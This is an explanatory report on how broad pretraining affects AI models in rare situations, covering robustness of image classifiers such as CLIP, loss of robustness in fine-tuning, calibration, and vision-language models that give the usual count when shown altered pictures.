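# Does broad pretraining make AI models behave better or worse in rare situations?

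## What broad pretraining is and how behaviour in rare cases is tested

Broad pretraining is the first stage in building most current AI models. Developers train a model on a very large and varied collection of text, images or video before training it for any particular job. Chatbot models start this way, as do a growing number of models that help with diagnosis, steer cars or move robot arms.

One argument for broad pretraining is that it can help in rare situations. No hospital's records contain every disease and no fleet of cars has met every obstacle, so a model trained only on such data will eventually face something new. A broadly pretrained model may have seen the same thing elsewhere. But broad pretraining also gives a model strong expectations about which things usually occur together, so it can give a confident, plausible and wrong answer when a case is unusual. Both effects are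 real, and which one matters more seems to depend on the kind of case.

Even rare situations come up repeatedly when a system is used enough. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people use language models so widely that events nobody saw during development will probably become prominent afterwards. Similarly, the driverless taxi company Waymo (2026) says its cars have travelled nearly 200 million miles autonomously, so something that happens once in ten million miles would have happened about twenty times. Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many situations that are each rare but together common.

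### From raw text to a working model

In pretraining, a model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents a convenient example, the largest model from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Unlike most developers, the team publishes its entire training process. It pretrained the model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and writing in many languages. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. A shorter "mid-training" stage continues the same exercise on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material.

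The result is a base model, which continues text well but is not yet much of an assistant. Post-training covers everything developers do next to turn it into an assistant or an agent. One method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples for one task or style of behaviour. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the outcomes, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions (including one for web search and one for tool use), merged them into a single model, and then fine-tuned it. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) reports that post-training datasets are often orders of magnitude smaller than pretraining datasets and narrower in topic.

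These stages overlap more than their names suggest. The K2 Team added records of agents at work as early as mid-training, and about 10 trillion of its pretraining tokens are synthetic. This makes it harder to attribute any later behaviour to pretraining.

Models that handle images and movement are trained in the same way. A vision-language model (VLM) learns from images and text together and answers questions about pictures. A VLM trained further to output movements for a robot or vehicle is called a vision-language-action model (VLA).

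Developers expect broad pretraining to help where task-specific data are scarce. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), describes older driving models, which map camera images straight to actions, as fragile in rare scenes that their training data under-represent. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire. The lanes around it may be physically clear, so a system that looks only for free space would drive on, while a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini can signal that the car should take another route. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, compares its approach to the way a person draws on a lifetime's experience to learn a new skill quickly. Both companies build such systems and are describing what they hope for, and Physical Intelligence's comparison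 is an analogy rather than a measured result.

### What counts as rare

A case can be rare in at least three ways, and broad pretraining may help with one but do little for another.

The simplest rare case is an object that the model seldom or never saw in training, such as an elephant on the road. Pretraining on the web has an obvious advantage here, because the web contains many examples of elephants. Another is a familiar object with one unusual feature, such as a car with furniture balanced on its roof. The model has seen thousands of cars, so it may overlook the unusual detail and give its usual answer. A third is a situation that requires an action seldom shown in training, whether or not the situation looks unusual.

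Robot research has the clearest account of this last kind. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, use the example of putting a lemon on a plate. Adding objects to the table makes the scene look new, but the correct movement stays the same. If the lemon is shifted instead, the arm must move differently even though the scene looks almost unchanged. *nuReasoning* (2026), a driving dataset, uses a related rule to select scenes. A rare object counts only if it gives the car a reason to brake or otherwise change what it does.

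Whether a case is rare depends on what the training data contain. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) define a difficult driving case as one with a probability near zero under the training data. By that definition, a snowy street stops being a difficult case once developers add snowy streets to the data. They point out that an earlier scheme listed traffic jams as anomalies, although some commercial driving systems operate only in traffic jams. Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the cases a model trained on and those it meets in use.

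Developers' claims that a task was "unseen" in training deserve some doubt, because outsiders can seldom check the training data and even the developers can struggle to. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) notes that most comparable open releases leave their pretraining data undisclosed or only partly documented. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot that made a reasonable attempt at cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task nobody had demonstrated to it. After a long search for where the robot had learned what an air fryer was, the developers found two episodes of their own in which a robot closes one, along with some material in a public dataset. They suspect that web pretraining supplied part of the rest.

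Average scores are a poor guide to how a model behaves in rare situations. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation* (2026) expresses a model's average error as the sum of its errors in different situations, weighted by how often each situation occurs. Suppose a model errs 5% of the time in ordinary situations and 80% of the time in a situation that makes up one case in 1,000. Its average error is then 5.08%, barely above its error in ordinary situations.

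### Knowledge that fills gaps and knowledge that gets in the way

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found both effects in one study, *Variable names provide priors*. They gave five large language models and a set of conventional statistical models example rows from tables of scientific measurements, then asked for the missing value in a new row. With five examples, the language models explained between 18% and 43% of the variation in the answers, while the three best conventional models did about as well as always guessing the average. With 100 examples, the two groups did equally well.

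When the researchers removed the column names, the language models lost the advantage they had with five examples, and when the researchers attached the names to the wrong columns, nearly all of the benefit disappeared. So the models were using what they had learned in pretraining about, say, soil or teeth to make up for the missing data.

Ma and colleagues then built examples that contradicted the textbook. The deflection of a beam, for instance, depends much more on its depth than on its width, and some of the examples swapped the two. They scored predictions from +1 (follows the textbook) to −1 (follows the swapped rule). When all five examples contradicted the textbook, the score fell to −0.86 with neutral labels in place of the names. With the real names, it started at 0.89 and fell only to −0.24. In a task on soil strength, the predictions followed the textbook even when every example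 contradicted it. The models also differed widely. In these conflicts, the names had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V3.2's predictions and a strong effect on Gemini 3 Flash's. All five models had broad pretraining, so breadth alone does not determine how closely a model follows the textbook when examples contradict it.

### When the common answer is the right one

It is tempting to call that stubbornness a flaw. Sometimes it is, but the arithmetic needs care.

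A model's prior is what it expects before it considers the evidence in a particular case. The correct way to combine the prior with the evidence is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by how many times likelier the evidence is under one answer than under the other. Suppose a condition occurs in 1 of 1,000 cases, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. A finding that is 100 times likelier with the condition than without it raises the odds to 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%, so the common answer is still right about ten times out of eleven. The condition becomes the more probable answer only if the finding is more than 999 times likelier with it. If the finding is 100,000 times likelier, the probability is about 99%. Choosing the common answer is therefore an error of reasoning only when the evidence outweighs the prior, and a test that counts every missed rare case as an error will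 also penalise some sound guesses.

A 9% chance of a fatal disease is ample reason to order another test, even though the best guess is that the patient doesn't have it. The prior also has to match the setting. In a specialist clinic where 1 patient in 10 has the condition, the same finding that meant a 9% chance before means a 92% chance. A model that learned its prior from the web could apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still get the wrong answer there.

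The same arithmetic is a reason not to make models always defer to the context they are given. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) studied models that answer questions using retrieved information, which may be wrong. They took questions that two models could answer correctly unaided and supplied a wrong context. The models were then right only 8% and 12% of the time, even though they were allowed to use their own knowledge. Pham and Tran also show mathematically that no fixed rule, whether "trust the context" or "trust your memory", can be best in every setting, because the right choice depends on how often the context is reliable.

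Some failures have little to do with weighing evidence in this sense. In a recognition-action gap, a model fails to act on a fact that its own output or internal state shows it has registered. *MWE-ECL* (2026) tested expressions with a literal and a figurative meaning, where an earlier passage settled which one applied. In 175 cases that passage went against the reading the model would otherwise prefer. DeepSeek V4 Pro could retrieve the deciding passage 98.9% of the time but followed it in only 80.6% of cases, though at least one other model followed it every time. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, found something similar in language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. As anomalies accumulated in a sequence, the models' predictions shifted towards a more complex rule, but their decision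 about whether to pay for a predictor that could use such a rule stayed the same regardless of the history.

### Two ways to run the test

Suppose a pretrained model does badly on rare cases. Did pretraining cause that? It depends on what the researchers compared.

One way to test the effect of pretraining is to compare a pretrained model with the same model trained from scratch on the task data alone, giving both the rare cases. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, did this with image classifiers. They measured effective robustness, which is how much a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its accuracy on ordinary data would predict. Pretraining helped when the test pictures contained something absent from the task data, such as an unfamiliar tint, but did almost nothing when the task data were misleading. For example,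 if nearly all the cats in the training photographs are indoors and nearly all the dogs outdoors, a classifier can learn to rely on the background, and pretraining does not correct this. The researchers proved why this happens in a simple linear model. The task data fully determine the model's behaviour on the kinds of input they cover, so the starting point that pretraining provides matters only for other kinds of input.

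This design can reveal harm from pretraining as well as benefits. In *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023), pretrained models performed as well on clean images of digits as models trained from scratch, but their performance fell much faster as noise increased.

Researchers often compare a broadly pretrained model with a narrow tool instead. This is easier to arrange but harder to interpret, because the tool usually differs in size and design too. Some studies control for more of these differences. Ma and colleagues tested the same model with the column names removed, which cut it off from much of its relevant knowledge. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) swapped the fine-tuning data of two models and measured 32 human-like biases. The biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the fine-tuning data. This is good evidence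 that fine-tuning is not their main source, but the two models also differed in size and architecture, so the study cannot attribute the biases to the pretraining data alone.

The other design tests one model in both ordinary and rare situations. Its most precise version uses counterfactual pairs, which are two test cases that are identical except for one detail that changes the right answer or action. If the model responds the same way to both, the detail had too little influence, and a difference in general difficulty can't explain the failure. But this design can't show whether broad pretraining caused the failure, because it doesn't include a model without broad pretraining. Such a model might also have failed on the rare case, or on both cases, and post-training could equally be the cause.

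Only a comparison of models can therefore show whether pretraining improved or worsened behaviour, but most recent studies compare cases rather than models, mainly for practical reasons. Itzhak and colleagues call it "costly and unrealistic" to pretrain the same model on different collections of data, even though they worked with small models. Nobody outside the developer could do this for the largest commercial systems.

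### Calibration

Calibration, unlike accuracy, concerns whether a model's confidence gives any warning of its errors. It is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 of them are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighting each group by its size.

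A good score on this measure doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is informative. *CALIBER* (2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) both point out that a model that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in every answer has no calibration error, even though its confidence does nothing to separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

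An average can hide poor calibration on rare cases in the same way. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, all at 90% confidence, and gets 880 of 950 ordinary cases and 20 of 50 rare cases right. Its calibration looks perfect because 900 of the 1,000 answers are right, even though it was right on only 40% of the rare cases.

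## Image classifiers given unfamiliar pictures

Image classifiers are small enough for university groups to train from scratch, so researchers can directly compare pretrained models with models that had no pretraining. Almost nobody can afford to do this with large language models.

Most of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as "goldfish" and "payphone". Several later test sets keep ImageNet's classes but change the pictures. ImageNet-V2 contains newly collected photographs that look much like the originals. ImageNet Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-R contains "renditions" such as paintings, sculptures and cartoons. ObjectNet contains everyday objects photographed from unusual angles.

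### Measuring effective robustness

A model that does well on sketches may just be a better classifier overall. Effective robustness is meant to separate this general skill from any special ability to handle shifted pictures. To measure it, researchers first test many standard models, trained only on ImageNet, on both ordinary and shifted pictures. The results usually fall close to a line, so a model's accuracy on ordinary pictures predicts its accuracy on shifted ones quite well. A model's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on shifted pictures minus the accuracy that the line predicts.

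Suppose standard models that score 70% on photographs score 40% on sketches, and those that score 80% on photographs score 52% on sketches. The line through these points predicts that a model scoring 75% on photographs will score 46% on sketches. If a pretrained model scores 75% on photographs but 58% on sketches, its effective robustness is 12 percentage points. A second pretrained model that also scores 58% on sketches but 85% on photographs has an effective robustness of zero, because 58% is what the line predicts for it.

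In practice the line is straighter after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore use

ER = Acc_shift − Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(Acc_ref) + b)

where Acc_ref and Acc_shift are the model's accuracies on ordinary and shifted pictures, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and a and b come from fitting the line to the standard models.

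Four points of effective robustness is a lot if standard models lose five points of accuracy when the pictures change, but not much if they lose 25.

### The early results

In 2018, Kaiming He and colleagues found that a model trained from scratch could often match a pretrained one if it trained for long enough, which left it unclear whether classifiers needed pretraining. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) accepted that pretraining might not raise ordinary accuracy but found other large benefits. Pretrained models performed better when some training labels were wrong, when some classes had few examples and when pictures had been deliberately altered. They were also better calibrated and better at detecting inputs unlike their training data.

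Much larger gains came in 2021 with CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions from the web. CLIP learns to match each image in a batch with its own caption rather than with the others. To use it as a classifier, researchers write a caption for every class ("a photo of a goldfish") and choose the one that CLIP scores as the best match for the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no further training on ImageNet.

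OpenAI compared CLIP with a standard network that had the same accuracy on ImageNet. CLIP scored about 51 points higher on renditions, 40 higher on ObjectNet and 35 higher on sketches, but only 6 higher on ImageNet-V2. Because the two models were equally accurate on ImageNet, these gaps are close to a direct measurement of effective robustness.

Much of the advantage survives further training on all of ImageNet. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) report scores for models with the same architecture. The model that started as CLIP scored 66% on renditions, 51% on sketches and 51% on ObjectNet, while a model trained only on ImageNet scored 38%, 28% and 26%. The CLIP model also scored six points higher on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so general skill accounts for some of the difference, though probably not most of it.

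### New kinds of picture and misleading training data

CLIP's small gain on ImageNet-V2 was typical of pretrained models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted a line to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet and compared it with 55 models that were pretrained and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on sketches. On ImageNet-V2, the best pretrained model had an effective robustness of only 1.80 points, even though the group included a model with a billion parameters that was pretrained on two billion captioned images.

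Their explanation comes from the proof about linear models mentioned earlier. It uses logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. Let W be the space that the training inputs occupy, which leaves out any feature that never varies in the training data. In the proof, training ends with the weights

ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init that lies outside W)

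where w* depends only on the training data and w_init is the set of weights the model started with. Pretraining can affect the final model only through w_init, so it makes a difference only outside W.

A logistic regression with two features, shape and tint, illustrates the reason. Each update to a weight is proportional to the feature it multiplies, so if every training photograph has zero tint, the tint weight never changes from its starting value. If that value is random, the classifier will react arbitrarily to tinted pictures. Pretraining may instead set it close to zero, because the model has already seen many tinted pictures in which the tint didn't matter.

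If the training photographs do vary in tint, and most of the green ones show frogs, training updates the tint weight to whatever value fits those photographs best, regardless of its starting value. The pretrained classifier then ends up with the same bias as the one trained from scratch.

This proof covers only a linear model that trains until it stops improving. To see whether the same thing happens in real networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in matching ways. In one version, only the test pictures were tinted, each at random. In another, half of the training pictures had a tint specific to their class, while the other half and all the test pictures had random tints, so tint was a useful clue in training but not in the test. In a third, the test pictures were upside down. In a fourth, half of the classes were four times as common as the other half in training, and the other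 half were four times as common in the test.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP and one other pretrained model on each version. Both had substantial effective robustness to unseen tints and upside-down pictures, but almost none to the misleading tint or the reversed class frequencies. Varying the strength of the misleading clue made little difference, except that pretraining helped somewhat when 90% of the training pictures had their class's own tint. Counterexamples, pictures with a mismatched tint, were then so scarce that they were almost a new kind of picture. They suggest that this could also explain earlier results in which pretrained language models learned more from a few counterexamples than other models did.

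Real collections of pictures are harder to sort into "new" and "misleading". The researchers trained a separate classifier to estimate how likely each test picture was to come from ImageNet rather than its own test set, then used the estimates to split each test set into familiar and unfamiliar pictures. For both sketches and renditions, pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on the unfamiliar pictures. Only 162 of about 50,900 sketches and 588 of 30,000 renditions were classed as familiar, so the robustness estimates for that group are rough. The unfamiliar pictures were also harder, which leaves more room for improvement, but the difference remained large when the researchers reweighted the pictures to make the two groups equally difficult.

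Pretraining helped neither group much on ImageNet-V2. A likely reason is that the dataset contains harder photographs rather than new kinds of photograph.

This suggests using pretraining to cover the variety and a small, carefully built dataset to remove the bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A model trained on it to recognise blond hair can therefore use gender as a clue and fail on blond men. Fine-tuning CLIP on all of CelebA gave very little effective robustness, while fine-tuning it on just 64 pictures gave high accuracy and high effective robustness. Half of the 64 were ordinary photographs and half were copies with only the hair colour changed, so nothing else could predict the answer.

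Although all 64 pictures showed women, the pretrained model generalized better to pictures of men than models trained from scratch on the same kind of data. Models trained from scratch also needed many more pictures to reach similar accuracy. In this case, pretraining made up for what the small dataset lacked but could not correct the large dataset's bias.

Pretraining can also leave a model sensitive to objects that are irrelevant to its new task. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model was pretrained on ImageNet, which has a class for tennis balls, and then trained on ten classes that did not include them. It remained highly sensitive to tennis balls, whereas a model trained from scratch on the ten classes was not. If tennis balls began to appear in the test pictures, the pretrained model would be the less robust of the two.

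### How much CLIP owed to drawings in its training data

Sketches are unfamiliar to a model trained only on ImageNet photographs, but CLIP was trained on images from the web, where drawings are common. Its success on sketches might therefore come more from having seen similar images than from an ability to handle new ones.

An early test seemed to rule out similarity between training and test images as the main reason for CLIP's robustness. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) trained CLIP models without the web images that were more similar to the test pictures than ImageNet's own images were. These models lost little accuracy and were still far more robust than ImageNet models with similar accuracy on ordinary pictures.

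But removing close matches doesn't remove every image in a style. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled 19,000 web images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions. They ran these classifiers on the reduced dataset from the 2023 test and found that at least 6.4% of it, around 11 million images, still consisted of renditions. They then used a strict threshold to select 57 million web images, almost all photographs, and trained CLIP on them from scratch.

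On cleaned-up test sets, the photograph-only model got 17.8% of renditions right, while a model trained on a random sample of the same size from the unfiltered web images got 39.6%. The photograph-only model did slightly better on photographs, at 39.7% against 37.0%, so it was not a worse classifier in general. When the researchers replaced 13 million of its training photographs with renditions, accuracy on renditions rose to 40.8% and accuracy on photographs barely changed.

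This explains a good part of CLIP's 2021 result on redrawn objects, but not its result on re-photographed ones. On a group of photographic test sets that included ObjectNet, the model trained only on photographs had as much effective robustness as CLIP models trained on the unfiltered images, so a wide range of photographs was enough for that robustness.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues call web-trained models' robustness to new styles an illusion, which is a little too strong. In their experiments, models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so training on photographs did help with drawings. The gap between the two kinds of training stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million images. The researchers expect it to persist in larger datasets but did not have enough clean data to check.

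Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, measured how far varied training data can make up for a lack of examples in the tested style. They trained small CLIP models on datasets of similar size and tested them on sketches of a fixed group of classes. Models trained almost entirely on photographs were 19.5% accurate. Accuracy rose to 30.1% when the training data also included clip art, infographics, paintings and quick doodles, but no sketches, and to 44.3% when it included sketches of the tested classes as well. Variety alone therefore closed a little over two-fifths of the gap. It didn't help with every style, because when the researchers held out doodles instead of sketches, the models failed on doodles however varied the rest of the training data was.

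Kempf and colleagues found that adding sketches of other classes to the varied training data slightly lowered accuracy on the tested classes, from 30.1% to 28.1%. They suspected that the models had learned a shortcut, that a sketch always shows one of the classes they had seen sketched. To check, they instead added sketches of things that were not among the test's possible answers, so that the shortcut could no longer produce a wrong answer. Accuracy rose to 36.9%, so whether more sketches helped or hurt depended on what they showed. The shortcut is much the same problem as the misleading tint, except that here the bias was in the broad training data itself.

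### Things that are rare on the web too

Broad pretraining is supposed to help with things that are rare in the task data but less rare on the web, though some things are rare on the web too. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how much rarity on the web matters. They counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets appeared in five large pretraining datasets. An image counted only if both its caption and an automatic image tagger indicated the concept. They then compared these counts with the performance of 34 models, made up of ten CLIP models and 24 image generators.

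Accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency. In other words, each tenfold increase in the number of examples bought about the same improvement. If the improvement were ten points, going from 100 examples to 1,000 would take 900 more images, and the next ten points would take another 9,000. (The ten points are only for illustration, since the slope varied between models and tasks.)

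Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do better on common concepts only because the training data is more likely to include images that closely resemble the test pictures. They studied a model trained after the 50 million images most similar to the test sets were removed from a set of 200 million. Accuracy fell, but it was still higher for concepts that appeared more often in the training data. The same was true of models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

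More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets, and the same concepts tended to be rare in all of them, so combining several web collections is unlikely to fill the gaps. The researchers built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 130,000 pictures of the 290 rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 of the CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by as much as 20 percentage points.

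The gap was smaller for larger models. Among the high-capacity models, each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet came with about 1.6 additional points on the rare concepts. Some of the gap may come from the concepts themselves, since telling one small brown snake from another is hard even with plenty of examples. The study did not include models without broad pretraining, which would have had even less to learn from. It gives a good idea of where the benefits of pretraining are small, but no evidence that pretraining made these cases worse.

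*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) did compare training methods, and its result is more encouraging. A class's accuracy tracked its frequency in the training data less closely for CLIP than for conventional supervised classifiers, which learn from a fixed list of labels, and the link weakened further as the datasets grew.

CLIP's training method explains much of this. A supervised classifier compares every picture with all 1,000 classes, so the common classes always compete with the rare ones. CLIP compares a picture only with the captions in the current batch. In one of the datasets studied, a batch of 1,024 pictures contained only about 600 of the 1,000 classes, and with web data the share is much smaller. When a rare class is the right answer, many of the common classes are absent from the batch, so the model can learn the rare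 class without competition from them.

Wen and colleagues tested this by training supervised classifiers with a random subset of the classes at each step. The classifiers' bias towards common classes fell to roughly that of a CLIP model trained on simple captions. More descriptive captions reduced CLIP's bias further. So CLIP's tolerance of uneven data comes partly from its training method, not just from the breadth of its data.

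When Wen and colleagues cut the rare classes down to one picture each, or none, a CLIP model trained from scratch on about 450,000 pictures also failed on them. It did much better with a text encoder (the part that processes captions) from a CLIP model already trained on web data, so broad pretraining clearly helped here with classes that the image data barely covered.

These findings are compatible with those of Udandarao and colleagues, because CLIP can be less sensitive to frequency than a supervised classifier and still do badly on the rarest concepts. Wen and colleagues also worked mainly with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while Udandarao and colleagues included thousands of other concepts and singled out the rarest.

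Adding more training data also brings diminishing returns. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models on pictures altered by noise, masks, corruption and changes of style. It measured how often an alteration made a model misclassify a picture it had previously classified correctly. On average, this rate fell by only 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images. By the paper's formula, going from 1.2 million images to 22 billion would lower the rate from about 36% to about 23%. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so the drop is not due to data alone.

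How the training data is selected seems to matter a good deal. The best model in the study, DINOv2-G, was trained on a curated collection and had a failure rate of 10.3%. Two models trained on roughly 155 times as much data came close but did not beat it. Most of the CLIP models did worse than the amount of their training data would predict, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to the quality of web images and captions. The models differed in too many other ways to be sure that data selection explains these results.

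### Losing robustness in fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model on a small dataset, which can remove much of the robustness they chose it for. To measure this loss, Hwang and colleagues built ImageNet-RIB, a benchmark of eight ImageNet variants that include sketches, renditions, cartoons and ObjectNet. For each variant, they fine-tune a model on that variant alone and test it on the other seven. All the models in the main comparison had already learned the classes by training on the whole of ImageNet.

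The table gives average accuracy on the variants a model was not fine-tuned on, for models of one architecture. The figures are derived from Hwang and colleagues' results for standard fine-tuning, which can change every weight.

| Pretraining data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1.28 million images) | 42% | 43% |
| ImageNet-21K (14 million images) | 57% | 51% |
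| OpenAI's CLIP data (400 million images) | 61% | 23% |
| LAION-2B (2 billion web images) | 60% | 22% |

The models with the broadest pretraining started with the highest accuracy and ended with the lowest. Their high starting accuracy alone doesn't explain the drop, because the ImageNet-21K model started almost as high and lost only about six points.

The models pretrained on web data also differed from the others in their training method, so Hwang and colleagues compared CLIP models pretrained on different amounts of data. The three models performed similarly before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then lowered average accuracy by 7 points for the model pretrained on 100 million images, 24 points for the one pretrained on 400 million and 33 points for the one pretrained on 2 billion. In the image research, this is the closest to direct evidence that more pretraining can make a model worse on unfamiliar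 cases, although the harm appears only after fine-tuning.

Nobody has a full explanation yet. Ordinary overfitting seems unlikely, because the web-pretrained models lost their robustness even though they learned the new pictures more slowly than the ImageNet-21K model did. Fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet photographs had the same effect, so the unusual style of the fine-tuning pictures isn't the cause. The size of the fine-tuning set does matter. A CLIP model fine-tuned on small portions of ImageNet got worse even at ImageNet itself.

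That may be why Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who fine-tuned most of their models on far more pictures, saw gains instead. But a small dataset doesn't always do harm, because their hair-colour model did well with only 64 pictures. That task had just two possible answers, and they searched for suitable training settings, whereas Hwang and colleagues used the same basic settings for every model. Hwang and colleagues also tried a much smaller learning rate, which limits how far each update can move the weights, but the loss still occurred.

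Leaving most of the model unchanged is a more reliable protection. When Hwang and colleagues trained only the final layer, the model pretrained on LAION-2B lost 2 points instead of 38, though models trained this way tend to learn the new task less well. Averaging the weights of the original model with those of several fine-tuned copies kept the drop to about 18 points. Robot developers face a similar trade-off when they train a vision-language model on a much narrower set of robot movements.

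## Pictures that contradict common knowledge

A sketch of a goldfish is an unusual kind of picture, but it shows an ordinary goldfish. Other pictures look like ordinary photographs but show a familiar thing with one detail wrong, such as a rabbit with four ears. Broad pretraining is less obviously helpful with these, because it has trained the model to predict two ears.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 554 pairs of images. For each pair, an image generator made a realistic picture with the usual number of some part, then edited it to change only that number. People checked every pair. The pairs cover 379 subjects, including geckos, cars, cottages and the Starbucks logo. Most of the numbers are small, because models count small groups best. In the main version of the test, each question has four answer choices, which always include the usual number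 and the number in the altered picture.

Sixteen vision-language models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The human scores are a little inflated because each answer is the majority vote of 25 people who had passed a screening test, but this is unlikely to explain much of the 48-point gap between people and models on the altered pictures.

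### Separating expectation from poor counting

Alzahrani and colleagues sorted the answers on altered pictures into three groups to check whether the wrong ones could simply be miscounts. On average, 49.5% were right, 39.1% gave the usual number and 11.4% gave another wrong number. The usual number therefore made up 77% of the errors. A model that picked at random among the three wrong options would have chosen it in a third of its errors.

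Some of those 39.1 points are probably miscounts that happened to match the usual number. If miscounts were spread evenly over the three wrong options, the 11.4 points on the other two would imply about 5.7 on the usual number, leaving roughly 33 points for answers based on expectation. This estimate is rough because miscounts tend to fall close to the true number, and the usual number is often close to it too. The multiple-choice format isn't responsible for the pattern, which also appeared when the models had to supply a number themselves. They were right 46.8% of the time and gave the usual number 39.3% of the time, which is about 74% of their errors.

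A model can do well on the normal pictures without counting anything, because recognising the rabbit is enough. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% on the altered ones. Two open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored 64.6% and 62.1% on the altered pictures.

The models did worst where the usual number hardly ever varies. On altered pictures of insects and other bugs, they gave the right number 20% of the time and the usual number 73% of the time. On altered pictures of housing, they gave the right number 82% of the time and the usual number 9%. A likely reason is that the number of chimneys varies among real cottages, while real flies always have six legs. But legs are also thin and numerous, and accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the true count was two to 20% when it was seven or more. At the higher counts, it is hard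 to tell whether errors come from expectation or from poor counting.

The models wrongly gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of the pictures with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with a part added. This matters because a missing part is more likely in real life than an extra one, as when a dog loses a leg or a machine loses a bolt.

### Attempts to change the answer

Alzahrani and colleagues then tried five changes to see what makes a model give the usual number. The table shows the average effect of each change on results for the altered pictures, in percentage points.

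| Change | Models | Right answers | Usual-number answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the subject's name with a general word | 16 | almost none | almost none |
| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warn that counts may be unrealistic | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Let the model reason before answering | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Strengthen attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

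Replacing "parrot" with "this animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must be recognising the parrot from the picture rather than needing the word to recall that parrots have two legs.

The researchers also tested this by making the subject harder to recognise. They blurred the background and all of the parrot except its legs, which stayed sharp enough to count. Accuracy rose modestly, so recognising the subject is part of the problem. The size of the gain is hard to interpret, because the sharp legs still show that the subject is a bird.

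Warning models that some of the images were digitally altered and telling them to count only what they could see raised their accuracy to 53.8%. The same warning barely changed people's accuracy, which was 97.8% with it and 97.5% without it.

For the reasoning test, the researchers let a small and a large model from each of two families reason for up to 16,384 tokens before answering. They compare the models' usual behaviour to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, the quick judgement people make before they think something through. The comparison is only partly convincing, because time to reason helped by only 3.8 points and should have helped much more if haste were the main problem.

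None of these changes closed more than about a tenth of the 42-point gap between normal and altered pictures. The researchers measured each change separately, so it's unclear whether the gains would add up if combined.

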